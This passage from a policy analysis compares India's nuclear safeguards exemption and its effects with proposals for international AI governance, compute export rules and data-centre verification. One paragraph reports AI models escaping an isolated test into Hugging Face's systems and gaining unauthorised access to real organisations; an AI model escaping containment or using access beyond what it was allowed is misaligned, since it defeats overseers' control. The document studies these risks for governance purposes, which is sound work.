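Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, wants to use agreements like India's to fix a weakness in the NPT. *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole* (Goldschmidt 2015) points out that comprehensive safeguards lapse when a state leaves the treaty. The state can then legally use its formerly inspected plants to make weapons. Agreements of the 1968 type, like India's, do not depend on NPT membership, so they would survive a state's withdrawal.

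Goldschmidt proposed that states sign such agreements in addition to their comprehensive ones, starting with enrichment and reprocessing plants. The second agreement would take effect only if the first ended, so it would cost almost nothing to run. Suppliers should insist on it before they transfer sensitive technology, because a government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to sign one. He wanted the nuclear-weapon states to go first, with plants they had already offered for inspection, followed by countries such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Otherwise, he thought, other states would see a double standard and be less likely to respect the rule.

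Goldschmidt argued that this second agreement would help even if a state ready to leave the NPT ignored it too, because leaving the treaty can be lawful but breaking the agreement never would be. The Security Council would therefore have firmer grounds to act. A state that wanted to avoid the breach would have to build new plants, which takes time. He admitted in 2015 that the idea had yet to gain traction. Ford later wrote in the *Fletcher Forum* that the question of withdrawal from the NPT "has languished".

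Goldschmidt's plan would cover plants that a country built itself, and the Indian dispute matters most for those plants. If Varadarajan is right about GOV/1621, an agreement that only followed the 1968 model might not keep such a plant under safeguards permanently. States could remove the doubt by copying paragraph 32 of India's agreement and omitting any mention of corrective measures.

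## What the agreement has changed since 2009

Supporters of the nuclear deal said it would increase India's electricity supply, while critics said it would lead India to build more bombs. Since 2009 India has bought large amounts of foreign uranium but has added no foreign reactors beyond those it had already arranged to buy. Its arsenal has kept growing, at roughly the pace critics estimated before the deal. India has also failed to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

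### Uranium and electricity

*Ensuring Fuel Security for India's Nuclear Energy Expansion* (Budhwar, 2026), a brief from an Indian defence think tank, reports that India's reactors ran at nearly half capacity in 2008 because they were short of fuel. From 2008–09 to 2024–25, India imported about 18,800 tonnes of uranium in various forms under IAEA safeguards. Its regular suppliers have been Kazakhstan, Russia, Uzbekistan and Canada. Imports for the inspected reactors are now around 800 tonnes a year. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco signed a contract worth about $2.6 billion to deliver about 8,300 tonnes between 2027 and 2035, which is more per year than India now imports in total.

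India could import most of this uranium only because of the 2008 exemption, since the NSG's rule requiring comprehensive safeguards had stopped nearly all sellers. *Uranium in India*, published by NIAS, a research institute in Bengaluru, also credits the American agreement with allowing the imports that the reactors needed to run at full capacity. Russia would probably have fuelled its first two reactors at Kudankulam without the exemption, because that sale predates the rule.

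The deal did less for construction. India had 15 power reactors with a capacity of 3,310 megawatts in mid-2006, and it now has 24 with 8,780. About 3,400 of the roughly 5,500 megawatts added came from seven reactors already under construction in 2006, including the two Russian ones. The other 2,100 came from three Indian-designed reactors, which India might have hesitated to build without foreign uranium to run them.

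Nuclear power has remained a minor source of electricity in India. It supplies 3.1 percent of the country's electricity, and in 2006 it made up about 3 percent of generating capacity, a slightly different measure. India missed its 2020 target of 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by more than half, and the government now promises 100,000 megawatts by 2047.

### Foreign reactors and the 2025 nuclear law

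India said in 2008 that it intended to buy reactors from American companies, but those companies have built none of them. Every foreign-supplied reactor now running in India comes from an arrangement made before 2008.

Russia has done better than the United States. It is building more units at Kudankulam, and a 2024 contract covers lifetime fuel for units 3 and 4, according to Wadhwa (2026). The exemption probably made these units possible, because the NSG's rule would otherwise have applied to them.

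A 2010 Indian law on liability for nuclear accidents was one obstacle for other suppliers, and Budhwar says it worried them for years. In December 2025 India replaced it with the SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India), which introduces graded liability. The Act also ends the government's near-monopoly. Indian private companies and joint ventures may now build, own and operate nuclear plants, according to IANS's *Pact with Australia paves way for India's nuclear power projects* (2026). If foreign reactor sales now pick up, the Act will be a large part of the reason, though no sale would be possible without the exemption.

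Accounts differ on why Australia agreed in July 2026 to supply uranium. The Week's *What made Australia finally decide to sell uranium to India?* (2026) credits the SHANTI Act with removing Australian concerns about India's nuclear laws. Mukherji's *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?* (2026) attributes the years of delay to concerns over safeguards. The second explanation better fits the long dispute over tracking uranium, and accident liability should matter more to a company selling reactors than to one selling ore. Australia has the world's largest uranium resources, but the first reports gave no volumes for the deal. India had already found enough uranium elsewhere to run its inspected reactors, so the deal is mainly valuable as insurance and as a source for future plants.

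### Whether imported fuel frees Indian uranium for bombs

Some critics said that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons. Two of them, the American arms control specialists Joseph Cirincione and Daryl Kimball, warned that India could go from making six to ten bombs a year to making several dozen (quoted in Tellis 2006, *Atoms for War?*).

Four physicists from India and Pakistan worked out how this could happen. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, reasoned as follows:

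1. Indian mines produced less than 300 tonnes of uranium a year. Power reactors using Indian fuel needed about 430 tonnes if they ran at 80 percent of capacity. The two reactors that made weapons plutonium, CIRUS and Dhruva, needed 35, and enrichment needed 10. Old stocks covered the gap but would run out by 2007.
2. The Indian-fuelled reactors on the civilian list would need about 300 tonnes a year, which India could import after the deal.
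3. If a planned mine at Nalgonda in southern India also opened, India would have 75 to 125 tonnes a year more than its uninspected plants needed after 2014.
4. India could put this surplus into an uninspected 220-megawatt power reactor and change the fuel seven times as fast as usual, so that the plutonium came out weapons-grade. Doing this all year would yield 150 to 200 kilograms of plutonium. It would also use 190 extra tonnes of uranium, or about 130 if India reused some of the spent uranium in other reactors.
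5. The surplus would be enough to run the reactor this way part of the time and make 60 to 100 kilograms a year. At 5 kilograms a bomb, that is 12 to 20 bombs.

Dhruva makes only 20 to 25 kilograms a year, so the increase would have been large. The physicists were unsure whether the refuelling machines could work that fast. As evidence that someone in India had considered the idea, they quote K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board. He advised listing as many reactors as possible as civilian in order to "conserve our native uranium fuel" for weapons-grade plutonium.

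Ashley Tellis, an Indian-born strategist at the Carnegie Endowment who supported the deal, answered that India neither wanted the largest possible arsenal nor needed imports to build one. India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could, and had about 78,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground. Tellis calculated that if India used a quarter of the core in each of its eight uninspected reactors to make weapons material for the rest of their working lives, they would produce over 12,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 2,000 bombs. Even then, those eight and all of India's other reactors would together consume at most about 36,000 tonnes of uranium, less than half the reserves. He called the fuel shortage a "transient problem" caused by too few mines and mills, which India was already correcting.

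Tellis counted the uranium in the ground, while the physicists counted what the mines delivered each year, so both calculations can be correct. But Tellis was too optimistic about how long the mining bottleneck would last. Twenty years later, India still depends on imports. Budhwar blames poor ore, deep deposits, slow permits and local resistance, and expects Indian mines to meet at most 30 percent of the future fleet's yearly needs. Cheap imports may have prolonged the shortage by making new mines less urgent.

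Tellis had a better point about how little uranium CIRUS and Dhruva needed. By the physicists' own figures, the two reactors used only 35 of the 475 tonnes India needed each year. A government short of uranium could have supplied them first and let the power stations run below capacity. The arsenal could therefore have kept growing at its old rate without imports. Imports mattered for the much faster growth that critics feared, because making weapons plutonium in a power reactor consumes so much fuel.

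He also rejected the charge that selling fuel to India would break the NPT's ban on helping others to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty lets members sell to a country like India if the goods are under safeguards, and several had done so for decades. If freeing up a resource counted as help, he argued, sales of oil or clean-coal technology would be illegal too. This argument is convincing as law but weaker as policy, because uranium was the material India was short of.

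### India's warheads and plutonium in 2026

India's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2012, without the jump that Cirincione and Kimball warned of. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated that India had 80 to 100 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) put the number at about 172, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put it at about 190 for January 2026. The arsenal has therefore grown by about seven warheads a year since 2012, near the bottom of the six to ten a year that the critics gave for the years before the deal. Hans Kristensen worked on all three estimates, so they are easier to compare but not independent.

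India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium also appears to have grown less than Mian and colleagues thought it might. They thought India had about 500 kilograms in 2006. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimated that India had produced about 730 kilograms, plus or minus 170, by the start of 2026, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal?* (2026). If India had made an extra 60 kilograms a year since 2014, as the physicists thought it might, that alone would have added about 700 kilograms.

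These estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because analysts calculate India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium from what they know about two reactors. IPFM's *Countries* attributes all of it to CIRUS, which closed in 2010, and Dhruva. If India had secretly made weapons plutonium in one of the eight uninspected power reactors, the calculation could miss it, and no inspector would be there to notice. But no public evidence points to this, and the number of warheads has not risen as it would have if India had made and used so much more plutonium.

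| Material | Estimated stock | Under safeguards | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade plutonium | 0.7 tonnes (± 0.16) | No | In weapons or available for them |
| Reactor-grade plutonium from uninspected reactors | 9.9 tonnes (± 5.3) | No | Breeder fuel, "strategic" reserve |
| Plutonium from inspected reactors | 0.4 tonnes | Yes | Civilian |
| Uranium enriched to about 30 percent | 5.7 tonnes (± 2) | No | Mainly submarine fuel |

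The largest disagreement is over the reactor-grade plutonium. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) does not count it as directly available for weapons, because India uses it in breeder fuel. Ahmed counts it as potential weapons material. Mian and colleagues assumed that a bomb would need 8 kilograms of this grade, so 9.9 tonnes would be enough for about 1,200 bombs. Carnegie Endowment (2016) explains that a widely reported figure of 2,000 warheads included plutonium still in spent fuel, which India would first have to reprocess in plants that it has had trouble running steadily.

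The deal slowed the growth of India's stock of uninspected plutonium. Mian and colleagues expected India's uninspected power reactors to produce about 2,000 kilograms of plutonium in 2007 but 1,250 a year after 2014, because eight reactors would have come under inspection by then. India opened them to inspectors on time, and it would have had little reason to do so without the deal.

At about 4 kilograms per warhead, 730 kilograms of plutonium is enough for about 180 warheads. India may therefore have already put nearly all its weapons-grade plutonium into warheads, and further growth would depend on new production and on missiles. The Week reports that the Federation thinks India is unlikely to make many more warheads than its launchers can carry. Kristensen and Korda add that India has been investing in longer-range weapons aimed at China. India's missile plans probably explain more of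 the growth in its arsenal since 2009 than uranium imports do.

### The fast breeder reactor

The uninspected breeder at Kalpakkam could change these numbers. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026) confirms that it started up on 6 April 2026. Mian and colleagues estimated that if the reactor ran at 80 percent of capacity, the uranium blanket around its core could yield about 130 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 25 bombs. Those 130 kilograms would be five or six times Dhruva's annual output.

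The breeder has achieved a first chain reaction but not full-power operation, and breeders elsewhere have often run badly. It has also cost more than twice the original estimate. To obtain weapons-grade material, India must reprocess the blanket separately from the core. The plant for reprocessing the breeder's spent fuel was due in 2014, but IPFM reports that India now expects it in December 2029. India could perhaps send some blanket material to another reprocessing plant before then, so 2029 is only a rough guide to when it could obtain that material.

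The deal is not to blame for the breeder or its plutonium. India began building the reactor in 2004, and the physicists, who disliked the deal, wrote that without it the reactor would still have gone uninspected and made the same amount of plutonium. But the United States lost an opportunity to have the breeders inspected, because it asked for inspections and then gave way. More will be at stake if the project succeeds, because India plans to follow the reactor with six more like it, according to Physics World's *India's first fast-breeder nuclear reactor achieves criticality* (2026).

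### Nuclear tests and export controls

Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, predicted in April 2006 that the deal would benefit non-proliferation only modestly. In testimony published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, he said India had got virtually all it wanted while the United States had got mostly hopes. India's record since then has largely matched his prediction.

India has kept its promise not to test, but it made that promise seven years before the joint statement. The deal gave India another reason to keep it, since India could now lose much of the foreign fuel for its inspected reactors if it tested. Carlson says India still refuses to host the four monitoring stations that the test ban treaty planned for its territory. He thinks this casts doubt on how firmly India means to keep its moratorium.

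In 2005 India promised to align its export controls with those of the main supplier groups. Carlson wrote in 2015 that it was not yet clear how well the controls worked. India has since joined three of the four main export-control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. The deal helped make India an acceptable member. India would have tightened some controls without the deal, because the UN Security Council has required every state to control such exports since 2004.

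### The bid to join the NSG

India applied to join the fourth group, the NSG, in May 2016 with American support, and ten years later it is still not a member. Pakistan applied a few days after India. The members met in Seoul that June and could not agree. China argued that a new member must belong to the NPT, and some other governments wanted to set common criteria for all applicants from outside the treaty before considering India.

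India's failure to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group has harmed it less than the publicity suggests, because the 2008 exemption already lets it buy reactors and fuel. Membership would give India a vote on future rules and a veto over any similar exemption for Pakistan, which helps explain why India wants to join and why Pakistan objects.

The exemption made India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group conceivable, but it also used up the suppliers' best leverage. In 2008 they could have asked India to stop producing weapons material in return for trade. By 2016 India already had the trade, and they could offer only membership. Carlson doubted that India was "like-minded" enough to join, since it had shown limited interest in meeting international nuclear norms.

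### Pakistan's response

Pakistani planners judge India by the nuclear weapons it could build. Ahmed, a Pakistani specialist, writes that they must count India's uninspected civilian plants and stocks as well as its military ones, including plutonium that is not weapons-grade or is still in spent fuel. In his account, India's growing capacity gives Pakistan a justification for enlarging its own stocks. Pakistan also cites that capacity as a reason to hold up talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. As long as Pakistan blocks the treaty, India can keep its 2005 promise to work for it without limiting its own production.

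The deal probably hardened Pakistan's position, because India got an exemption and Pakistan did not. It is harder to show that the deal enlarged Pakistan's arsenal. Ahmed wrote in 2017 that Pakistan's military programme had been growing steadily for a decade and a half, so the growth began before the 2005 statement. The Indian enrichment, reprocessing and breeder plants that worry him most would have existed without the deal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pakistan had about 170 warheads in January 2026, the same as a year earlier, although they expect the number to rise. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that are thought to have nuclear roles. That conflict has probably given Pakistan stronger reasons to arm than India's fuel contracts have.

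### Whether the exemption became a precedent

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has never given another country an exemption like India's, although Pakistan has asked for equal treatment. But the number of governments willing to engage in nuclear trade with India grew quickly. By Carlson's count, ten more countries had followed the United States in signing nuclear cooperation agreements with India by 2015.

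China's reactor sales to Pakistan are the closest thing to an imitation of the Indian exemption. China has completed several power reactors there since 2008, all under IAEA safeguards. It has defended the sales as a continuation of cooperation that began before it joined the NSG in 2004, and has not relied on the Indian exemption. China was selling reactors to Pakistan long before the deal with India, so the sales would probably have continued without it. But the exemption made it awkward for the United States to object that Pakistan lacked comprehensive safeguards, since Washington had just persuaded the NSG to overlook the same thing in India.

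Tellis's legal defence of the deal rests on a reading of the NPT that would permit sales to Pakistan and Israel as readily as to India. Their position has remained different for political reasons, above all because no major power has been willing to press their case with the whole NSG as the United States did for India.

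## Which states stand outside the leading AI group, and what they object to

A small group of states and companies builds the most capable AI models or controls the chips they need. The group is mostly American, with China second. This divides states in practice, but no treaty sorts them into two classes as the NPT does, and none requires any country to open its AI data centres to inspectors. Governments outside the group complain that others are deciding how they may use the technology. They mostly ask for access and a say in those decisions, and several also want international verification.

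### Who has the models and the chips

The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Developers train and run these models on accelerators, specialised chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines. American export law covers much of this chain, so American officials can decide who gets the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent. The largest system it recorded, in March 2025, had 200,000 accelerators.

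India's government said in early 2026 that its subsidised national pool for researchers and start-ups had about 38,000 accelerators, less than a fifth as many as that one American system. Private companies in India own more. The table compares India with three other states that have large AI plans. All four import their advanced accelerators, mostly from American designers.

| State | Computing | Models made at home | Signed the September 2026 call for verification? |
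|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 38,000 accelerators in the national pool | Sarvam's, up to 105 billion parameters | Not by 22 September |
| United Arab Emirates | A campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 gigawatts | Falcon, K2 Think | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Data centres planned by the state-backed company Humain | ALLaM, for Arabic | Not listed on 21 September |
| Brazil | A state plan worth 23 billion reais for 2024–2028, including a supercomputer | Sabiá, for Portuguese | Not listed on 21 September |

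Money alone does not remove this dependence. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of India and the Emirates, concludes that complete sovereignty over AI is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on the United States or China.

India's position in the AI supply chain is much better than its position in nuclear trade was after 1974. In November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The signers belong to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership of suppliers and buyers. Nuclear suppliers organised to keep technology from India, whereas Pax Silica includes it. But India still buys AI chips from abroad, so it could lose its supply, as it lost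 its supply of nuclear fuel at Tarapur.

### Export rules that sort states and customers

The closest thing yet to an NPT-style division in AI was an American export rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that put the world's countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced accelerators almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, faced a ceiling of roughly 50,000 accelerators each for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its ceiling by agreeing with Washington on technology security.
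- China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.

The second tier resembled India's 2008 bargain, because a state could get more technology by accepting conditions. But the supplier set those conditions alone, and no other government voted on the tiers.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security echoed the complaint of states outside the leading group, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

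Older licensing rules stayed in place, under which the Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed licences for the most advanced chips and India generally did not. In November 2025 Washington allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The two Gulf states have therefore already accepted some outside scrutiny in return for chips, though from the US government rather than an international agency.

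Under a newer American rule, companies have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to rent Nvidia chips that they could not import. An operator in Asia or the Gulf that wants American chips now has to know who rents them, although the rule doesn't rank host countries.

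### What governments and laboratories propose

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Norway and Finland, is the proposal that comes closest to an inspection agency for AI. It asks companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by 22 September. The signatories included Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States, China or India, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

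The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Government.nl's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models within their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of discretion. Oversight stays with national authorities, and the text provides for no international inspectors. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth.

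Two other plans would involve many more countries. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He wants to negotiate it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia would take part in the drafting as G20 members, but the Emirates is not a member.

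The AI industry is divided over limits on development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants laws that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let governments block risky training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to develop AI at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September several executives signed an agreement with President Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation.

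| Proposal | Who drafts it | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Norway and Finland, with other signers | Nobody yet; any new institution would need its own agreement |
| Paris Call | France and the other signers | The signers, politically but not legally |
| UN framework | UN member states | Potentially every member, depending on its legal form |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, with the G20 | The governments that agree to it |
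| Amodei's plan | Anthropic's chief executive, for legislators to take up | Frontier laboratories, by law |
| OpenAI's limits | OpenAI, with other laboratories | The laboratories that agree |

None of these proposals binds an outside state today. The politics are nearly the reverse of 1968, when the two superpowers wrote the NPT and asked everyone else to sign. The September call came from smaller and middle powers, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Outside states now have more reason to fear that the leading states will refuse all inspections than that they will impose an unequal inspection treaty.

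### What India has said

India set out its approach as host of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Guterres told the opening session that "a handful of countries" could not decide the future of AI (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The summit's declaration concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI and describes its guidelines as "voluntary and non-binding" (Embassy of India, Belgrade). Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China. The CADE Project's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later count of 91. If the text had asked more of the leading countries, the United States or China would probably not have endorsed it.

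Prime Minister Narendra Modi has supported common rules in general terms. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, he proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety by design and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. At the G7 in June 2026, he presented India's principles, which include national sovereignty (Prokerala's *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit* (2026)).

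India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, emphasized national sovereignty over AI at the UN General Assembly on 26 September. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," he said, according to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He said countries should choose which models to develop and how to use them. Four days earlier, as other governments pressed for oversight of frontier models, he had warned that AI must not create new divides and that the Global South's concerns must be heard (Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026)).

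India accepts limits on some uses of AI. In November, its UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

India stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may explain India's decision, and warns that the country risks isolation. On 3 December Jaishankar said that India needed stronger capabilities of its own and trusted partnerships (Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026)).

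India does not appear to have applied its nuclear argument to AI. In these statements its leaders do not compare AI rules with the NPT, speak of "apartheid", or demand that the leading countries stop first. India's delegate Trivedi wanted the nuclear powers to freeze production in 1967, but India has not taken up the 2026 calls for an AI slowdown, the loudest of which come from the heads of leading American laboratories. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) explain that India is not at the frontier and cares more about adopting AI widely and managing the consequences. The incentives also differ, because China's bomb threatened India and brought it no benefit, whereas Indian companies can use American and Chinese models.

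Some Indians want a tougher line. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), the journalist Mithun MK criticised the BRICS summit that India hosted in September for discussing access to AI while ignoring the warnings about its development. He urged India to support a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside frontier companies, and insisted that American and Chinese companies must not be able to use the pause to preserve their lead. That condition resembles India's old complaint about treaties that left the nuclear powers' advantage intact.

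### What other outsiders object to

Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the General Assembly that the Global South could not become merely "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions. He also objected that poorer countries might supply the water, energy and land while most of the profit went elsewhere. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports both speeches. Germany is much richer, but its foreign minister also complained that companies in only two countries held most AI patents.

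These governments differ on oversight. Briceño thought national laws could not control a technology that crosses every border. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. They also supported an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Many outsiders seem to see access and oversight as parts of one bargain, much as Article IV of the NPT offered nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb.

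### Comparisons with nuclear rules

The best-known comparison between AI and nuclear oversight came from inside the frontier group, when OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the IAEA might not be the best model. Guterres makes a narrower comparison that supports regulating companies rather than dividing states into classes. He told the Security Council in November that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

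In Pakistan, Zeeshan Ahmad recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), and asks whether the Global South will own AI or merely rent it. Eisenhower's offer is a closer comparison than the NPT for now, because states outside the leading group are mainly arguing about the terms on which they can obtain AI. The NPT comparison would become much closer if a treaty let current leaders keep models that it forbade others to build, but no government has proposed one.

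### Stricter duties for the leaders, or the same for all

The leaders' accidents are a good reason to put heavier duties on them. According to MK, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Few states host developers whose models could do this, so requiring every country to run the same inspections would be expensive for poor countries and would find very little.

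The argument for equal duties is that both models and computing can move between countries. People can copy open-weight models anywhere and remove their safeguards, a risk that the developers acknowledged in the Paris Call. Chinese laboratories have used chips in other countries. If inspectors could visit only American and Chinese sites, a developer could move its work to a data centre in a state with no duty to admit them. Equal rules would also meet India's 1967 demand that everyone be inspected on the same terms.

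A capability threshold could combine the two approaches. The same rule would apply to everyone, but in practice only the developers of the strongest models would have to do much. Unlike the NPT's cut-off date, a threshold would not permanently assign any state to a class. The drafters would still have to decide where to set it, and outsiders have good reason to want a say in that.

The kind of limit also matters to latecomers. If every country stopped training new models, the United States would keep its lead over India. Trivedi's nuclear freeze resembled such a halt. A ceiling on capability would let India keep building until it caught up. India would find a ceiling easier to accept, provided it could get the chips it needed and someone could check that the leaders were not secretly exceeding the limit.

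## What self-selected inspection would do for AI data centres

An AI agreement on the Indian model would let a state list the data centres that inspectors may enter and keep the others closed. Inspectors could count the accelerators at the listed sites with today's methods, but checking what those accelerators compute would require equipment that nobody has yet deployed at scale. The state would not need many accelerators at the closed sites to train a powerful model. The main verification proposals of 2025 and 2026 are not modelled on India's agreement, so applying its clauses to computing is largely inference.

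### Weighing plutonium and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors start with the amount of plutonium a plant held at the last count, add what it received or produced, subtract what it sent away, and compare the result with what they measure now. A gap means loss, error or diversion. The IAEA's strength depends on such measurements, and no equivalent exists for AI capabilities, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

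Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The counterpart to a plant's itemised list of nuclear material is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates this inventory as hard to introduce at present, because no international body has the power to demand it. A state that signed an India-style agreement would grant that power at its listed sites, which would remove part of the difficulty.

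An inventory shows that the chips are present, but not what they are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose "compute accounting", in which the operator declares its large computing jobs and inspectors check that these jobs account for all the computing the chips could have done.

As an illustration, suppose a state lists 80,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. In 30 days they perform about 8.3 × 10^25 operations. If the declared jobs add up to only 6 × 10^25, the missing 2.3 × 10^25 is slightly more than the estimated training computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An error of just 5 percent would be about 4 × 10^24, enough to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 2024. The figures for both models come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed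 Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

Nuclear measurements have errors too, but a kilogram of plutonium weighs the same however the operator has run the plant. A chip's output depends on how hard the operator ran it, so inspectors would have to measure that as well. The main methods differ in what they can show:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking serial numbers on site | The declared chips are present | Labour-intensive, with no information about use |
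| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | The chip's approximate location | Little coverage during shipping and storage |
| Power meters, with reruns of declared jobs | Whether the declared jobs account for the total | Unsolved technical problems |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside the chips | Which code and data the chips used | Insecure chips may need replacing |
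| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | False declarations and hidden sites | Results depend on how well insiders keep secrets |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think such checks could start within about a year and propose reserving visits for risky exports or suspicious results. Visits are possible now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring.

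Companies and armies will not want foreigners reading their models and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this:

1. As a job runs, equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it.
2. The state later loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
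3. Software there confirms that the data match the string and tests them against the agreed rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often make up for technology that is still missing. A state that chose its own terms might refuse that extra access, as India did when it negotiated its Additional Protocol.

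### A list that the state controls

India's Annex covered every reactor that India had promised to open to inspection. It was weak because India left other facilities out, and the same weakness would be more serious in computing.

An illustrative state has 100,000 accelerators of the kind described above. It lists 80,000 for inspection and leaves 20,000 off the list. It wants to train a model using 10^26 operations. California's frontier AI law applies above that level, which is about one and a half times the estimated training compute of GPT-5.

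- **All 100,000 accelerators:** 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days
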